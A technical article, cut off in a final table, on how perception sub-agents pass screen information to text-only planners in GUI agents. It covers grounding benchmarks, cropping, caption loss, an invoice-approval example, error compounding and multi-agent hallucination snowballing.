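*FineState-Bench* (Ji, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses 2,209 screenshots, each with an exact state for the agent to set, such as a slider value or a switch position. It marks each control with two boxes, one around the whole control and one around the part that changes its state. For an automatic payment setting, the first box might contain the words "Auto-pay" as well as the switch, and the second only the switch. Agents found the whole control far more often than the part that changes its state.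 The best model, UGround-7B, reached the exact state in only 22.8% of cases on average.

The models in that test, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, are now old, but one of its experiments is still relevant to perception sub-agents. When GPT-4o first located the target and passed its bounding box to Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini's score rose by 14.9 percentage points. A handoff can therefore improve the receiving model's actions even when the model that locates the target is weak at finding small controls.

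*ComponentBench* (Guan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on 2,910 short web tasks covering 97 types of control, and a program checked the final state of each task. In one task, the page shows three similar small tables labelled Orders, Invoices and Payouts. The agent must filter only the Invoices table for late payments in euros, then press that table's "Apply" button. A model can change the wrong table even if it reads every word on the page correctly.

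GPT-5 mini completed 83.1% of the tasks with a screenshot and the accessibility tree, but only 48.9% with the screenshot alone. GPT-5.4 did slightly better without the tree, completing 83.8% of the tasks compared with 81.5% with it. The gap for GPT-5 mini combines reading and clicking errors, because the agent selects controls by identifier when it has the tree and by coordinates when it doesn't.

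All three tests score actions. A sub-agent that only reports that auto-pay is off has an easier job because it doesn't have to click the switch, but it also gets no feedback from the screen if it is wrong.

### How researchers score grounding

For a grounding test, people mark each target with a box in advance. The model's answer counts as correct if its point (x, y) lies inside:

x_min ≤ x ≤ x_max and y_min ≤ y ≤ y_max

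The score is the number of correct points divided by the number of requests. Suppose the "Approve" button for invoice 4471 is 96 pixels wide and 32 high, with its centre at (1224, 806). Its box runs from (1176, 790) to (1272, 822). A point at (1180, 795), near the corner, gets full credit, and a point at (1224, 846), below the box, gets none.

The latest scores come from *GroundCascade* (Phoulady and Ahmady Phoulady, 2026), the *UI-Venus-2 Technical Report* (2026) and *GroundAnything* (2026). ScreenSpot-Pro has 1,581 requests on high-resolution professional software, and UI-Vision has 5,479 requests. OSWorld-G and its refined version use desktop screens. ScreenSpot-V2 is an older, easier test.

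| Test | System | Score | Reported in |
|---|---|---|---|
| ScreenSpot-Pro | GPT-6 Astra | 92.7% | Phoulady and Ahmady Phoulady |
| ScreenSpot-Pro | GPT-5.5 with GUI-Lens, a cropping method | 87.9% | Phoulady and Ahmady Phoulady |
| ScreenSpot-Pro | GroundCascade | 85.3% | Phoulady and Ahmady Phoulady |
| OSWorld-G-Refined, visible targets only | GroundCascade | 88.4% | Phoulady and Ahmady Phoulady |
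| OSWorld-G-Refined | UI-Venus-2-27B | 79.1% | *UI-Venus-2 Technical Report* |
| OSWorld-G | GroundAnything | 81.2% | *GroundAnything* |
| UI-Vision | GroundCascade, two-stage version | 72.3% | Phoulady and Ahmady Phoulady |
| ScreenSpot-V2 | GroundAnything | 95.6% | *GroundAnything* |

Progress has been fast, since GPT-4o scored just 0.8% on ScreenSpot-Pro. But a model that scores 92.7% still misses about one click in 14 on screens like these. Comparisons between rows need care because the teams used different prompts and numbers of model calls.

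In 54 of the 564 requests in OSWorld-G-Refined, the target isn't on the screen and the right answer is to refuse. Phoulady and Ahmady Phoulady left these out and got 451 of the other 510 right, or 88.4%. If their system had returned a screen location for each of the 54 instead of refusing, it would have scored 80.0% on the full test.

Requests for controls that aren't on the screen matter more when the planner can't see the screen. If the perception sub-agent wrongly reported an "Approve" button, the planner will request a click on it, and the grounding model is the last component that could detect the error. *Do GUI Agents Know When Not to Act?* (2026) sets the rule that an agent should stop, rather than substitute another action, when the screen contradicts or doesn't support the instruction. Models often break this rule. *VenusBench-GD* (2025) describes models that comply with a request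 for text in the upper right corner when the text is in the upper left.

A model taught to refuse impossible requests may also reject valid ones. *MEGA-GUI* (2025) added a yes-or-no check before grounding to determine whether the screen offers a place to carry out the instruction, and measured both the absent targets it caught and the valid requests it rejected. Developers have to choose which of these errors to reduce at the expense of the other. For a payment, a needless refusal usually does less harm than a click on the wrong invoice.

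A target can also exist but be out of sight. *IGG* (2026) has 601 tasks in which the agent must first reveal the target, for instance by scrolling, hovering or waiting. Qwen3-VL succeeded on 30.8%, and on 56.9% when the instruction described how to reveal the target. The model could therefore carry out many procedures that it didn't work out itself, which fits the hidden operation blindness that Choi and colleagues found on OSWorld. With or without hints, Qwen3-VL solved none of a group of eight tasks in which it had to move an object that covered the target.

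The standard tests use still screenshots, so they don't measure what happens if the list of invoices moves before the click. They also score every miss as zero, so a point at (1224, 846) gets the same score whether it hits blank space, which wastes a step, or the next invoice's "Approve" button, which may send money. A team choosing a grounding model for this job could test candidates on its own screens and count how many misses land on another active control.

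### A second, closer look

Many recent systems improve grounding by looking again at an enlarged crop around their first guess, much as Lei and colleagues' agent does. *GUI-Eyes* (Chen, Shao and colleagues, 2026) trained a small model, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, to decide whether it needs a second look and how large the crop should be.

In one example, the instruction is to remove page numbers from a document. The model first outputs the point (1400, 250) and a crop size of 900 by 900 pixels. The crop around that point starts 950 pixels from the left edge of the screenshot and at its top edge. The model then points to (495, 276) on the crop, and the software adds the offset of (950, 0) to get (1445, 276). The target's box runs from (1297, 267) to (1511, 289), so the final point is correct, but the first was 17 pixels too high.

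Chen and colleagues trained the model by reinforcement learning on 3,000 examples. In the best setting, 60% of the reward depended on whether the final point fell inside the box, 10% on the format of the answer and 30% on the crop. The crop's part of the reward was

a × exp(−α(d/σ)²) + b × (area of the target inside the crop ÷ area of the target)

Here d is the distance from the crop's centre to the target, and the other letters are constants. The first term rewards a crop close to the target, even if it misses, and the second rewards a crop that contains the whole target. Using both terms gave 44.8% on ScreenSpot-Pro, compared with 39.7% for the first alone and 41.7% for the second alone.

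The paper compares that 44.8% with 40.2% for a fixed crop and 30.2% for no crop. The no-crop figure equals the score of a different model, GUI-R1-3B, in the paper's main table, so the 14.6-point difference between 44.8% and 30.2% reflects different training as well as cropping.

Methods that add further looks or searches without retraining the model give better evidence that a second look helps. OS-Atlas-7B alone scores 18.9% on ScreenSpot-Pro in Chen and colleagues' table. *MHVF* (2026) lists six such methods applied to the same model, with scores from 31.0% to 49.7%, though one of them also uses GPT-4o as a planner.

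Icons have been harder to locate than text. GUI-Eyes located 62.8% of text targets but only 15.7% of icons, slightly fewer icons than an earlier model found without cropping. A newer method in *Your VLM Knows What to Inspect* (2026) helped more, raising Qwen3-VL's icon accuracy from 35.8% to 67.9% in office software and from 14.1% to 40.6% in design software. These gains in locating icons don't show that the model can tell whether a switch is on.

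Cropping can also turn a correct answer into a wrong one by removing the context that identifies the target. In Phoulady and Ahmady Phoulady's ScreenSpot-Pro test, the second look corrected 184 errors but made 42 correct answers wrong. Their crop is half the screen's width and height. On the 2560×1440 invoice screen, a crop that size around the "Approve" button would cut off everything within 584 pixels of the left edge. If the invoice numbers are there, the model sees a column of identical buttons with nothing to tell them apart. A full-width strip of the row would keep the number, status, amount, switch and button together.

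GroundCascade compares a model's answers from the full screen and from a crop, to keep the repairs that a second look makes and avoid the losses. If the two points differ by no more than 1% of the screen's width and height, it accepts the one from the crop. Otherwise it runs a second model on the full screen and a crop. If the two models' crop answers roughly agree, it uses the one from the model whose answer moved less between the full screen and the crop. If only their full-screen answers agree closely, it uses one of those, and if neither pair agrees, it gets a final answer from a crop that covers all the candidates. This method scored 2.7 percentage points higher than the best single model with two looks, using an average of 2.56 model calls per request. It can't catch an error when the first model picks the same wrong place both times, which happened in 117 of the 232 remaining errors.

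## What the planner receives: descriptions, element lists and answers

Descriptions, element lists and answers each keep some kinds of information and drop others, so a perception sub-agent can read every field on an invoice screen correctly and still not give the planner the one it needs.

| Form | Example for invoice 4471 | What survives | What the planner loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free description | "Invoice 4471, for $1,250.00, has a green Verified label" | The general layout and whatever the model mentions | Exact positions, and any detail the model leaves out |
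| List of controls | "Approve" button, enabled, box from (1176, 790) to (1272, 822) | Names, positions and states of controls | Plain text such as the status label, and often which row a control belongs to |
| Coordinates alone | (1224, 806) | A place to click | What is there and what state it is in |
| Answer to a question | "Auto-pay: on" | The fact the planner asked about | Everything else, including a warning nobody asked about |
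| Conversation | The description above, then "Auto-pay: on" when the planner asks | Whatever the planner thinks to ask about | Details it has no reason to ask about, and time |

A free-text description is easy to produce and any language model can use it, but its omissions are ambiguous. If it doesn't mention the auto-pay switch, the planner can't determine whether the switch is off, out of view or left out of the description.

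A list of controls reduces this ambiguity by giving each control an entry that includes its state. Software can build the list from the accessibility tree, which helped GPT-5 mini so much in Guan and colleagues' test, or a vision-and-language model can build it from pixels. However, a list for a page of invoices may contain 20 identical "Approve" buttons. To find the right one, the planner has to compare each button's vertical position with that of the invoice number, so the list must include the number even though it isn't a control.

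Coordinates alone leave a text-only planner with no way to check what it is about to press.

The wording of a specific question can determine which model makes the decision. A question such as "Can I approve invoice 4471?" leaves the whole decision to the smaller model. The planner keeps the decision if it instead sends "What does the status column show for invoice 4471?"

### The information limit

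Let Y be the fact the planner needs, S the screen and M the handoff. If the perception sub-agent makes M only from S, then

I(Y; M) ≤ I(Y; S)

Here I(Y; M) is the mutual information between the fact and the handoff, the average number of bits by which knowing M reduces uncertainty about Y. This result, called the data-processing inequality, means that summarising or reasoning cannot make the handoff more informative about the fact than the screen it came from.

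Suppose auto-pay is on for half of all invoices, so knowing the position of one invoice's switch gives one bit of information. A sharp screenshot and a description that always reports the position correctly both carry the full bit. A description that omits the switch and anything correlated with it carries none of it. If the sub-agent reports the wrong position 10% of the time, whichever way the switch is set, the handoff carries about 0.53 bits. If resizing has made the switch illegible, the screenshot itself carries no information about its position.

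The limit holds only if M comes from S alone. If the sub-agent also reads the accessibility tree or looks up the invoice in a database, the handoff can carry more information than the pixels do, and the limit then applies to the combined inputs.

The inequality also doesn't determine how much of the available information a particular planner can use. For example, a text-only planner can't read a screenshot, but it can get everything it needs from the words "auto-pay: on".

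A sub-agent can send the planner a shorter report if it knows the question. If a screen lists 20 invoices, each with a switch that is independently and equally likely to be on or off, the sub-agent needs 20 bits to report every switch. If the planner asks only about invoice 4471, one bit is enough. The saving is usually much larger on real screens, which also contain dates, suppliers, amounts and warnings. But a one-word answer can't be reused for other questions, so if the planner later needs the amount, the sub-agent has to look at the screen again.

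### What a description loses when nobody knows the question

*CaptionQA* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) measures how well a caption can stand in for an image. A vision-and-language model describes the image without seeing the questions. A text-only model, Qwen2.5-72B, then answers multiple-choice questions using only the caption. The gap is the difference between this score and the first model's score when it answers the same questions from the image.

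The benchmark has 33,027 questions about 657 images, about 50 per image. It has no category for application screens. The closest images are screenshots of documents, such as tax forms and financial reports, and of online shop pages. Yang and colleagues removed questions that a text-only model could answer too often without the image, and they used two vision models and human reviewers to check the rest.

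Most questions include the option "Cannot answer from the caption". A correct answer scores 1, a wrong answer scores 0, and this option scores 1/K + 0.05, where K is the number of ordinary options. With four ordinary options it scores 0.30, slightly more than the 0.25 expected from guessing. A caption that omits a fact therefore loses fewer points than one that gets it wrong. Yes-or-no questions don't offer this option, so if the caption doesn't mention a switch, the reader has to guess whether it is on.

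The gaps below are in percentage points, and the last column averages the other four.

| Describing model | Everyday photos | Documents | Shop pages | Robotics and first-person scenes | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 11.3 | 6.7 | 5.0 | 13.8 | 9.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 12.0 | 10.1 | 5.0 | 15.8 | 10.7 |
| Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B | 12.1 | 10.1 | 4.9 | 17.0 | 11.0 |
| GLM-4.1V-9B | 17.1 | 7.8 | 6.6 | 24.9 | 14.1 |
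| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 19.4 | 8.5 | 8.8 | 29.1 | 16.4 |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 22.4 | 18.5 | 14.5 | 27.5 | 20.7 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 34.1 | 28.7 | 25.0 | 41.8 | 32.4 |

GPT-5 answered nearly 98% of the questions correctly when it had the images, so most of the loss comes from the handoff. On documents, the loss is about one question in 15. Some of the gap may come from switching the reader from GPT-5 to Qwen2.5-72B, but probably not much, because Qwen was only slightly less accurate than GPT-5 when both read the same captions.

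Models that read images about equally well can differ widely in how useful their descriptions are. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and LLaVA-OneVision-7B were 1.1 points apart when they answered from the images, but 17.2 points apart when a reader answered from their captions alone. A team choosing a perception sub-agent should therefore test the text each candidate produces.

Longer captions score higher, but the gains shrink as length grows. When asked for a very short caption, models wrote 21 words on average, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's captions scored 53.8%. When told to "Describe this image in detail", they wrote 317 words on average, and Claude's score rose to 79.0%. When asked for a very long description, they wrote 471 words, and Claude gained only two more points.

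Yang and colleagues also tried giving the models a list of topics to cover, such as object attributes and table structure. Most captions were worse than when the models were simply asked for a long one. GPT-5's score on documents fell from 90.0% to 72.4%, because models tended to treat the list as a form and fill it with brief phrases. The result shows that a template can reduce what a model reports, but it doesn't rule out asking for a few named values, because the topics were general and the same for every image in a domain.

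The size of the describing model matters too. In *Perception-Consistency Multimodal Large Language Models Reasoning via Caption-Regularized Policy Optimization*, Tu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave a text-only model captions from four sizes of Qwen2.5-VL and asked it visual reasoning questions. It answered 66.1% correctly with captions from the 3-billion-parameter version, 70.4% with the 7-billion version and 75.1% with the 32-billion version. The 72-billion version added only 0.2 points. Using a very small sub-agent to save money can therefore make the planner less accurate.

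### Replacing stored screenshots with text

An agent that keeps descriptions of past screens instead of the screenshots has to write them before it knows which details it will need. *Read Before You Use* (Kim, Min and Jung, 2026) tested how often such descriptions are enough, using 245 cases, each with a question and a stored memory of text and images that contained the answer. A judge model, GPT-6-Luna, had selected these cases by reading the memories with the dataset's reference captions in place of the images.

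The researchers then replaced the images with captions from one of two small models and asked the judge again. The memory still contained enough information to answer the question in 60.8% of cases with GPT-4o-mini's captions and 67.3% with Qwen3-VL-4B's. In most of the other cases, it contained only some of the necessary facts.

The prompt required a description of three to six sentences that would let someone who couldn't see the image answer questions about it. The description had to include visible text, numbers and the state of the interface.

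One question is about what appears beside the mouse cursor on a Windows desktop, and the correct answer is a small loading spinner. GPT-4o-mini's caption mentions the wallpaper, the clock and several application icons but omits the spinner. Qwen3-VL-4B's caption places the cursor over a "small gear icon" that probably indicates settings. An agent given that caption might click the gear, whereas it would wait if it knew about the spinner.

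Kim and colleagues also had Qwen3-VL-4B answer the questions. It was right 53.9% of the time with the original images, 48.6% with its own captions and 46.9% with GPT-4o-mini's. With the reference captions, its accuracy rose to 75.6%. Text can therefore be easier for a model to use than an image if it contains the right details. The gain may be inflated, because the judge had chosen the cases for which the reference captions were sufficient. Some of those captions may also include background knowledge. For example, one calls a whiteboard "Maya's", which the photo may not show.

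Adding Qwen3-VL-4B's caption to the image gave 52.1%, so the extra text didn't help. But a stored image can help answer later questions about details the caption omitted, such as a spinner.

### Letting the planner ask again

*Be My Eyes* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) pairs a small vision model, the perceiver, with a text-only model, the reasoner. The perceiver receives the image and the question. The reasoner asks it for details, works on the problem and asks again if something is missing. After at most five turns, the perceiver gives the final answer based on their conversation.

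The researchers fine-tuned the perceiver on conversations about 12,145 questions, with GPT-4o playing both roles. They discarded questions that GPT-4o failed to answer correctly in eight attempts. These failures typically occurred because the image was too complex or abstract to describe in words, so the training data leaves out many of the hardest cases.

They tested the system on MMMU and the harder MMMU Pro, which contain college-level questions with images, and on two sets of visual maths problems, MathVista and MathVision. The perceiver in these results is Qwen2.5-VL-7B, and all scores are percentages.

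| Test | Perceiver alone | GPT-4o with the image | GPT-4o as text-only reasoner, with perceiver | DeepSeek-R1 with perceiver | DeepSeek-R1 without any image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU | 54.0 | 68.3 | 64.6 | 67.4 | 54.8 |
| MMMU Pro | 39.8 | 56.7 | 49.9 | 57.2 | 36.8 |
| MathVista | 65.1 | 65.6 | 68.3 | 72.7 | 37.1 |
| MathVision | 27.4 | 36.4 | 32.8 | 48.5 | 42.6 |

With the perceiver's help, DeepSeek-R1, which can't process images, beat GPT-4o on three of the four tests. But part of this advantage comes from stronger reasoning, since DeepSeek-R1 scored higher on MathVision without the image than GPT-4o did with it.

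The two GPT-4o columns give a better idea of the handoff's effect, because the same model reasons in both. Working through the perceiver lowered GPT-4o's score by 3.7 points on MMMU, 6.8 on MMMU Pro and 3.6 on MathVision, but raised it by 2.7 on MathVista. On MMMU Pro, Huang and colleagues found a sizeable group of questions that GPT-4o answered correctly from the image but got wrong with the perceiver, often because of a perception or communication error. They also found a slightly larger group that the perceiver got wrong alone but the pair answered correctly.

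Follow-up questions raised scores by only 0.6 to 1.8 points. Without them, when the perceiver could send only one description, GPT-4o as reasoner scored 64.0% on MMMU, 48.3% on MMMU Pro, 67.2% on MathVista and 31.0% on MathVision. The gain was probably small because the perceiver knew the question from the start, so its first description could already focus on what mattered.

*SeeingEye* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) combines conversation with a written record. A 3-billion-parameter vision model can extract text from the image, crop it, or divide it into a four-by-four grid and describe selected parts. It updates the record after each step and sends it to an 8-billion-parameter text-only model, which either answers or requests more detail. The exchange lasts up to three rounds. In one example, the question is about an animal on a poster, but the first record describes only a church building.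 After a closer look at part of the image, the vision model adds a person holding a dove.

Zhang and colleagues call this record structured, but its published format has only three fields: a free-text description of everything visible, a confidence level of low, mid or high, and the text-only model's feedback. If the vision model overlooks a switch, no field is left empty to show that it is missing. Any benefit therefore probably comes more from the closer looks and repeated rounds than from the format.

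SeeingEye scored 60.8% on MMMU, compared with 51.6% for the single model Qwen2.5-VL-32B and 55.0% for GPT-4o-mini. Taking the best of three runs raised Qwen2.5-VL-32B's score to 60.7%, at a slightly higher cost than SeeingEye's (1.23 cents per question against an average of 1.16). The nine-point rise suggests that the researchers may have counted a question as correct if any of the three runs got it right. A deployed model couldn't benefit from this, because nobody would know which run to trust.

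The most relevant result for an invoice agent is on OCRBench v2, which tests how well models read text in images. SeeingEye scored 34.0%, barely above the 33.3% its vision model scored alone. The second model improved reasoning but could do little to improve how accurately the system read text. On MIA-Bench, which tests how well models follow complex instructions about images, SeeingEye scored lower than both single models.

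In the test of repeated rounds, SeeingEye scored 34.2% with one round, 36.8% with two and 44.6% with three. If accurate, this is a much larger gain over one-shot descriptions than Huang and colleagues found. The paper labels all three as scores on the Vision version of MMMU Pro, but its main results list SeeingEye at 33.3% on that version and 44.6% on the Standard version. The three figures may therefore mix two tests, so the size of the gain is uncertain.

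### OpenClaw's settings for incoming images

OpenClaw can describe an image attached to a message before its main model replies. A user might send it a screenshot of the accounts software and ask it to approve invoice 4471 if the two conditions hold.

By default, OpenClaw describes only the first attachment, and a failed description doesn't block the reply. Both defaults appear in the *Media understanding* page on OpenClaw's main documentation site and in a longer version on a second site. The longer version also gives the prompt, which is "Describe the image." plus guidance on length, and a limit of 500 characters, beyond which OpenClaw trims the description.

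The two versions differ on what happens to the original image. According to a general statement on the second site, the model always receives it. According to the main site, the text replaces the image once OpenClaw has described it successfully. OpenClaw can still pass on the original if the description failed, the user has turned descriptions off, or OpenClaw didn't select that attachment.

Passing on the original image helps only if the main model accepts images. If it does, OpenClaw normally skips the description and sends the image directly, according to the second site. If the main model is text-only, OpenClaw's web chat keeps a reference to the image so that an image tool or a separate vision model can inspect it later.

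A user can also choose a small local model to write the descriptions. OpenClaw's *Ollama vision and image description* shows how to do this with Qwen2.5-VL-7B and warns that local vision models may need longer timeouts and can crash on limited hardware.

Suppose the description succeeds and the auto-pay switch is on. With the default prompt, the planner might receive this:

> The screenshot shows an accounts payable application with a list of supplier invoices. The selected row is invoice 4471 for $1,250.00, with a green "Verified" label in the status column. A navigation bar on the left links to the dashboard, suppliers, payments and reports. Each row has a blue "Approve" button, and a search box and a date filter sit above the table. The layout is uncluttered. The invoice appears ready for approval.

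This invented description is 447 characters long, and every statement about what is on the screen is correct. Adding "Its auto-pay switch is on." would have taken 26 more characters and stayed within the limit. The model described the navigation bar and the search box instead because nothing in the prompt made the switch a priority. A longer description might have mentioned the switch in its last sentence, but OpenClaw could then have cut that sentence.

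A 500-character description is roughly 80 words, much closer to CaptionQA's very short captions than to its 317-word ones. Users can raise the limit, process all attachments and replace the prompt. For someone who regularly sends invoice screenshots, using the prompt to request the status, amount and auto-pay position would probably help more than raising the limit. That prompt would be less useful for other images, because a fixed prompt can't cover every question.

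### A handoff for the invoice screen

A safer handoff starts with a specific request. Based on the user's conditions, the planner asks the perception sub-agent for the number, amount, status and auto-pay setting of invoice 4471, along with its "Approve" button. The request leaves out the amount and status that the conditions require, so the sub-agent can't simply repeat them.

In this example, a notification covers the auto-pay switch when the software captures the screen. The sub-agent returns the following record, with positions in pixels on the full 2560×1440 screen:

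| Field | Exact text | State | Location | Capture time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invoice number | "4471" | Visible | (312, 796) to (360, 816) | 14:02:07 |
| Amount | "$1,250.00" | Visible | (604, 796) to (700, 816) | 14:02:07 |
| Status | "Verified" | Visible | (842, 796) to (914, 816) | 14:02:07 |
| Auto-pay switch | None | Not visible | None | 14:02:07 |
| Approve button | "Approve" | Enabled | (1176, 790) to (1272, 822) | 14:02:07 |

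With the exact text, ordinary code can compare the status with "Verified" and the amount with "$1,250.00". With a summary such as "the invoice has passed its checks", the planner would have to guess which word was on the screen. The switch has no text of its own, so its state needs a separate field that allows "on", "off" and "not visible". Without "not visible", the sub-agent would have to guess or leave the field blank when the switch was out of view.

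The locations help show that the values belong together. All four visible items overlap vertically, which suggests they are in the same row. If the status had come from the row below, its box would be about 40 pixels lower and the software could reject the record. The software supplies the capture time, since the model can't read it from the image unless a clock is visible. Each field could also have a confidence value, but this would be useful only if it reflected how often the model is right.

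Because one required field is "not visible", the agent closes the notification and captures the screen again at 14:02:11. It requests the whole row a second time, as the status could have changed in those four seconds. The new record has the same text in the other fields and this entry for the switch:

| Field | Exact text | State | Location | Capture time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auto-pay switch | None | Off | (1050, 794) to (1094, 818) | 14:02:11 |

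The planner now has a value for every condition and can approve the invoice. This format protects against omissions but not misreadings. If the sub-agent had read "4417" as "4471", the record would still be complete and its boxes would line up. If the switch had remained hidden after the second capture, the agent should have asked the user instead of approving the invoice.

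## How a perception error spreads through a task

A complete record with one wrong value contains nothing that would make the planner stop. Suppose auto-pay is on for invoice 4471, but the perception sub-agent reports it as off and reports everything else correctly.

1. The planner compares the report with the user's conditions. The status is "Verified" and auto-pay appears to be off, so the planner decides to approve.
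2. The click lands on the right button and the screen changes to "Approved". The agent's second look confirms that the click worked, but not that the agent should have clicked.
3. The agent shortens the finished step to "Approved invoice 4471 ($1,250.00, Verified, auto-pay off)" and stores it in memory. The summary leaves out the capture time and any sign that "off" was one model's reading of a small switch.
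4. The next day, the user asks the agent to pay by bank transfer every approved invoice that auto-pay won't cover. The agent finds invoice 4471 in its memory and transfers $1,250.00. Auto-pay sends the same amount, so the company pays the supplier twice.

The agent has recorded the misreading as fact, so if the user asks about the transfer, it can cite its own record that auto-pay was off.

*CUA-Skill* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a real Windows agent that stores its steps in a similar way. The agent works by running skills, which are short reusable procedures such as opening a file, from a library. After each skill, it adds a summary of the outcome to its memory. At every later step, the planner consults that memory when it searches for the next skill, when it picks one and when it fills in details such as a file name, so a wrong summary can influence all three. This planner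 also receives the current state of the screen at each step, so it has a chance to notice when the screen conflicts with its memory, whereas a text-only planner has to wait for the sub-agent's next report.

### Why the planner rarely notices

A text-only planner can compare a report only with other text, such as the user's request, its own memory and earlier reports. This catches some errors, such as when the sub-agent misreads the amount as $1,520.00 and the request has $1,250.00. But a switch misread as "off" can go unnoticed, because "off" is a normal value and lets the planner continue.

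The two misreadings of the switch therefore have different consequences. If the sub-agent reports auto-pay as on when it is off, the agent declines to approve the payment, and the user will probably ask why. If the sub-agent reports auto-pay as off when it is on, the agent pays and nobody has a reason to check. A planner that double-checks only surprising reports will miss this second, more expensive error.

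Asking again helps less than it seems to. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that auto-pay is on for half of all invoices and the sub-agent misreads the switch 10% of the time, whichever way it is set. After one report of "off", the probability that the switch really is off is 90%. If a second reading also gives "off", and its errors are unrelated to the first reading's, the probability rises to

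0.9² ÷ (0.9² + 0.1²) = 0.81 ÷ 0.82 ≈ 98.8%

If the same model processes the same pixels again and repeats its mistakes, the probability stays at 90%. The planner receives the same two answers either way, so it can't determine how much to trust the second one.

More reasoning doesn't help, because it can't supply information about the switch that the handoff lacks. A single-model agent may also trust a wrong statement in its own notes over the screenshot, but it still has the screenshot and can correct itself.

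### The arithmetic of a long task

Let e be the probability that a step introduces an error that goes uncorrected and makes the task fail. If e is the same at every step and errors at different steps are independent, the probability that all n steps succeed is

P(success) = (1 − e)ⁿ

With e = 0.02 and n = 50, this gives 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36%, so an agent that gets 98% of its steps right fails nearly two-thirds of its 50-step tasks.

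If a check detects a share d of the errors and the agent repairs a share r of those, the effective error rate becomes e(1 − dr). With d = 0.8 and r = 0.9, the rate falls from 0.02 to 0.02 × (1 − 0.72) = 0.0056, and success over 50 steps rises to about 76%.

| Errors per step | 10 steps | 50 steps | 200 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2%, no check | 82% | 36% | 2% |
| 1%, no check | 90% | 61% | 13% |
| 2%, with the check (0.56% effective) | 95% | 76% | 33% |

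This check helps more than halving the sub-agent's error rate would. Improving the detection rate from 80% to 95% would raise success over 50 steps to 86%, while repairing every detected error would raise it only to 82%. These figures don't account for false alarms, which take time and can lead an agent to change something that was correct.

Chen and colleagues' tests of *CUA-Skill* allow a rough check of the formula. Single-action skills had a 94% success rate. Across all 478 skills, which average 3.75 actions, the rate was 76.4%, close to the 79% that the formula predicts (0.94^3.75). But the formula fits individual applications badly. Excel skills averaged 4.4 actions and had a 100% success rate, while skills for Amazon's website averaged 2.4 actions and succeeded only half the time. Success therefore depends on which screens the agent has to work with as well as the number of steps.

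### When errors repeat

The formula assumes that errors at different steps are independent, which is doubtful for screen reading. A model that misreads one style of switch will probably misread it on every invoice.

Clustered errors can make error-free runs more common than the formula predicts. In an extreme case, an agent might make an error at every step in 2% of its runs and none in the rest. Its average error rate is still 2% per step, but it completes 98% of its 50-step tasks instead of 36%. A developer therefore can't predict task success from the average error rate alone.

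Shared errors also weaken the checks. About half of the errors that remained in Phoulady and Ahmady Phoulady's grounding test were mistakes that the first model had made on both looks. Suppose that half of the invoice agent's errors are of this kind, so that the check repeats them and detects none. If it works as before on the other half, the effective rate is

0.02 × (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.28) = 0.0128

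The success rate over 50 steps is then about 53%, so the check adds 17 percentage points instead of the 40 calculated by assuming independent errors. A check that uses different evidence, such as the accessibility tree, is less likely to repeat the sub-agent's mistakes than a second question to the same model.

A wrong value can also cause new errors. If the agent's memory contains "auto-pay off" and the software includes that memory in the prompt for the next reading, the model may repeat the old answer instead of reading the image.

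### Hallucination snowballing

In *Visual Multi-Agent System* (September 2025), Yu, Xu and colleagues studied this effect in groups of vision-and-language models. They use the term "multi-agent visual hallucination snowballing" for cases where one agent makes a false statement about an image and later agents accept and build on it.

In their set-up, one agent writes an answer about an image, a critic suggests improvements and the next agent revises the answer. Every agent receives the image but learns what earlier agents found only from their text. The researchers connected the agents in four ways: in a chain, in layers, through random links and in a dense arrangement they call circular.

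Performance started to fall when the discussion reached five turns, and by 20 turns the group did worse than a single agent.

Yu and colleagues trace this to the models' attention, the mechanism that determines how strongly each part of the input influences the output. In LLaVA-NeXT-7B, an open model, the average share of attention on vision tokens, which come from the image, fell from 0.165 at the first turn to 0.099 at the tenth and 0.063 at the twentieth. Attention to the instruction text, which includes what earlier agents wrote, rose over the same turns.

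The researchers also identified a small group of vision tokens that seem to matter most. Attention to these tokens rises to a single peak in the model's middle layers and then falls. When they blanked out a quarter of these tokens in those layers, the model's score on a test of whether objects are present in an image fell from 85.2 to 52.9. Blanking out a random quarter of the vision tokens lowered it only to 78.9. By the twentieth turn, the share of vision tokens with this pattern had fallen from 1.22% to 0.10%.

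To measure snowballing, the researchers defined a score that gives more weight to hallucinations that travel further:

HS = (1/N) × Σ hᵢ ÷ (1 + exp(D/2 − dᵢ))

N is the number of agents, and hᵢ is the severity of a hallucination, which GPT-5 rates on a 100-point scale. dᵢ is how far the hallucination has travelled, and D is the total distance through the system. If D is 10, a hallucination at distance 1 counts for about 2% of its severity, and one at distance 9 counts for about 98%. An early mistake that the next agent corrects therefore adds almost nothing.

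Their remedy, ViF, passes some visual information directly from one agent to the next. It selects the vision tokens with the single attention peak, adapts them to the instruction with a small neural network and adds them to the next agent's input, alongside the image and text. It also shifts some attention back to the image in the middle layers. Across the four arrangements, ViF lowered the snowballing score by an average of 34–40%. Ordinary test results improved much less, by 2.4–3.8% for six small models averaged over eight benchmarks.

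ViF's training also updates the language model, which could improve the results even without the relay. However, ViF helped only marginally with a single agent, so probably much of the benefit comes from how the agents share information. Five methods designed to reduce hallucination in a single model did little to help a group of agents. The best lowered the snowballing score by 5%, and the worst raised it by 18%.

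The evidence that errors snowball is stronger than the evidence for why they do. Each turn adds text to the input, so the image's share of attention might fall even if the agents made no errors. Blanking out tokens shows that a model needs them to answer correctly, but not that their decline caused the snowballing.

The models in this study had 7 to 34 billion parameters and answered questions about general images and videos, so the numbers don't carry over to screen agents. The results are still worrying for split agents, because the errors spread even though every agent had the image. A text-only planner never receives the image, and it can't use ViF because it can't process vision tokens. If the planner accepts images, sending it a crop of the relevant row along with the report is simpler than using ViF.

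### Do multi-agent systems amplify errors?

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, measured error amplification across 260 combinations of model, task and arrangement. The tasks included web research, financial analysis, software engineering and a crafting game, but not operating a desktop from screenshots. The researchers compared the errors in the agents' recorded runs with those of a single agent, whose factor is 1:

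| Arrangement | Error amplification |
|---|---|
| Centralized: one agent directs the others and checks their work | 4.4 |
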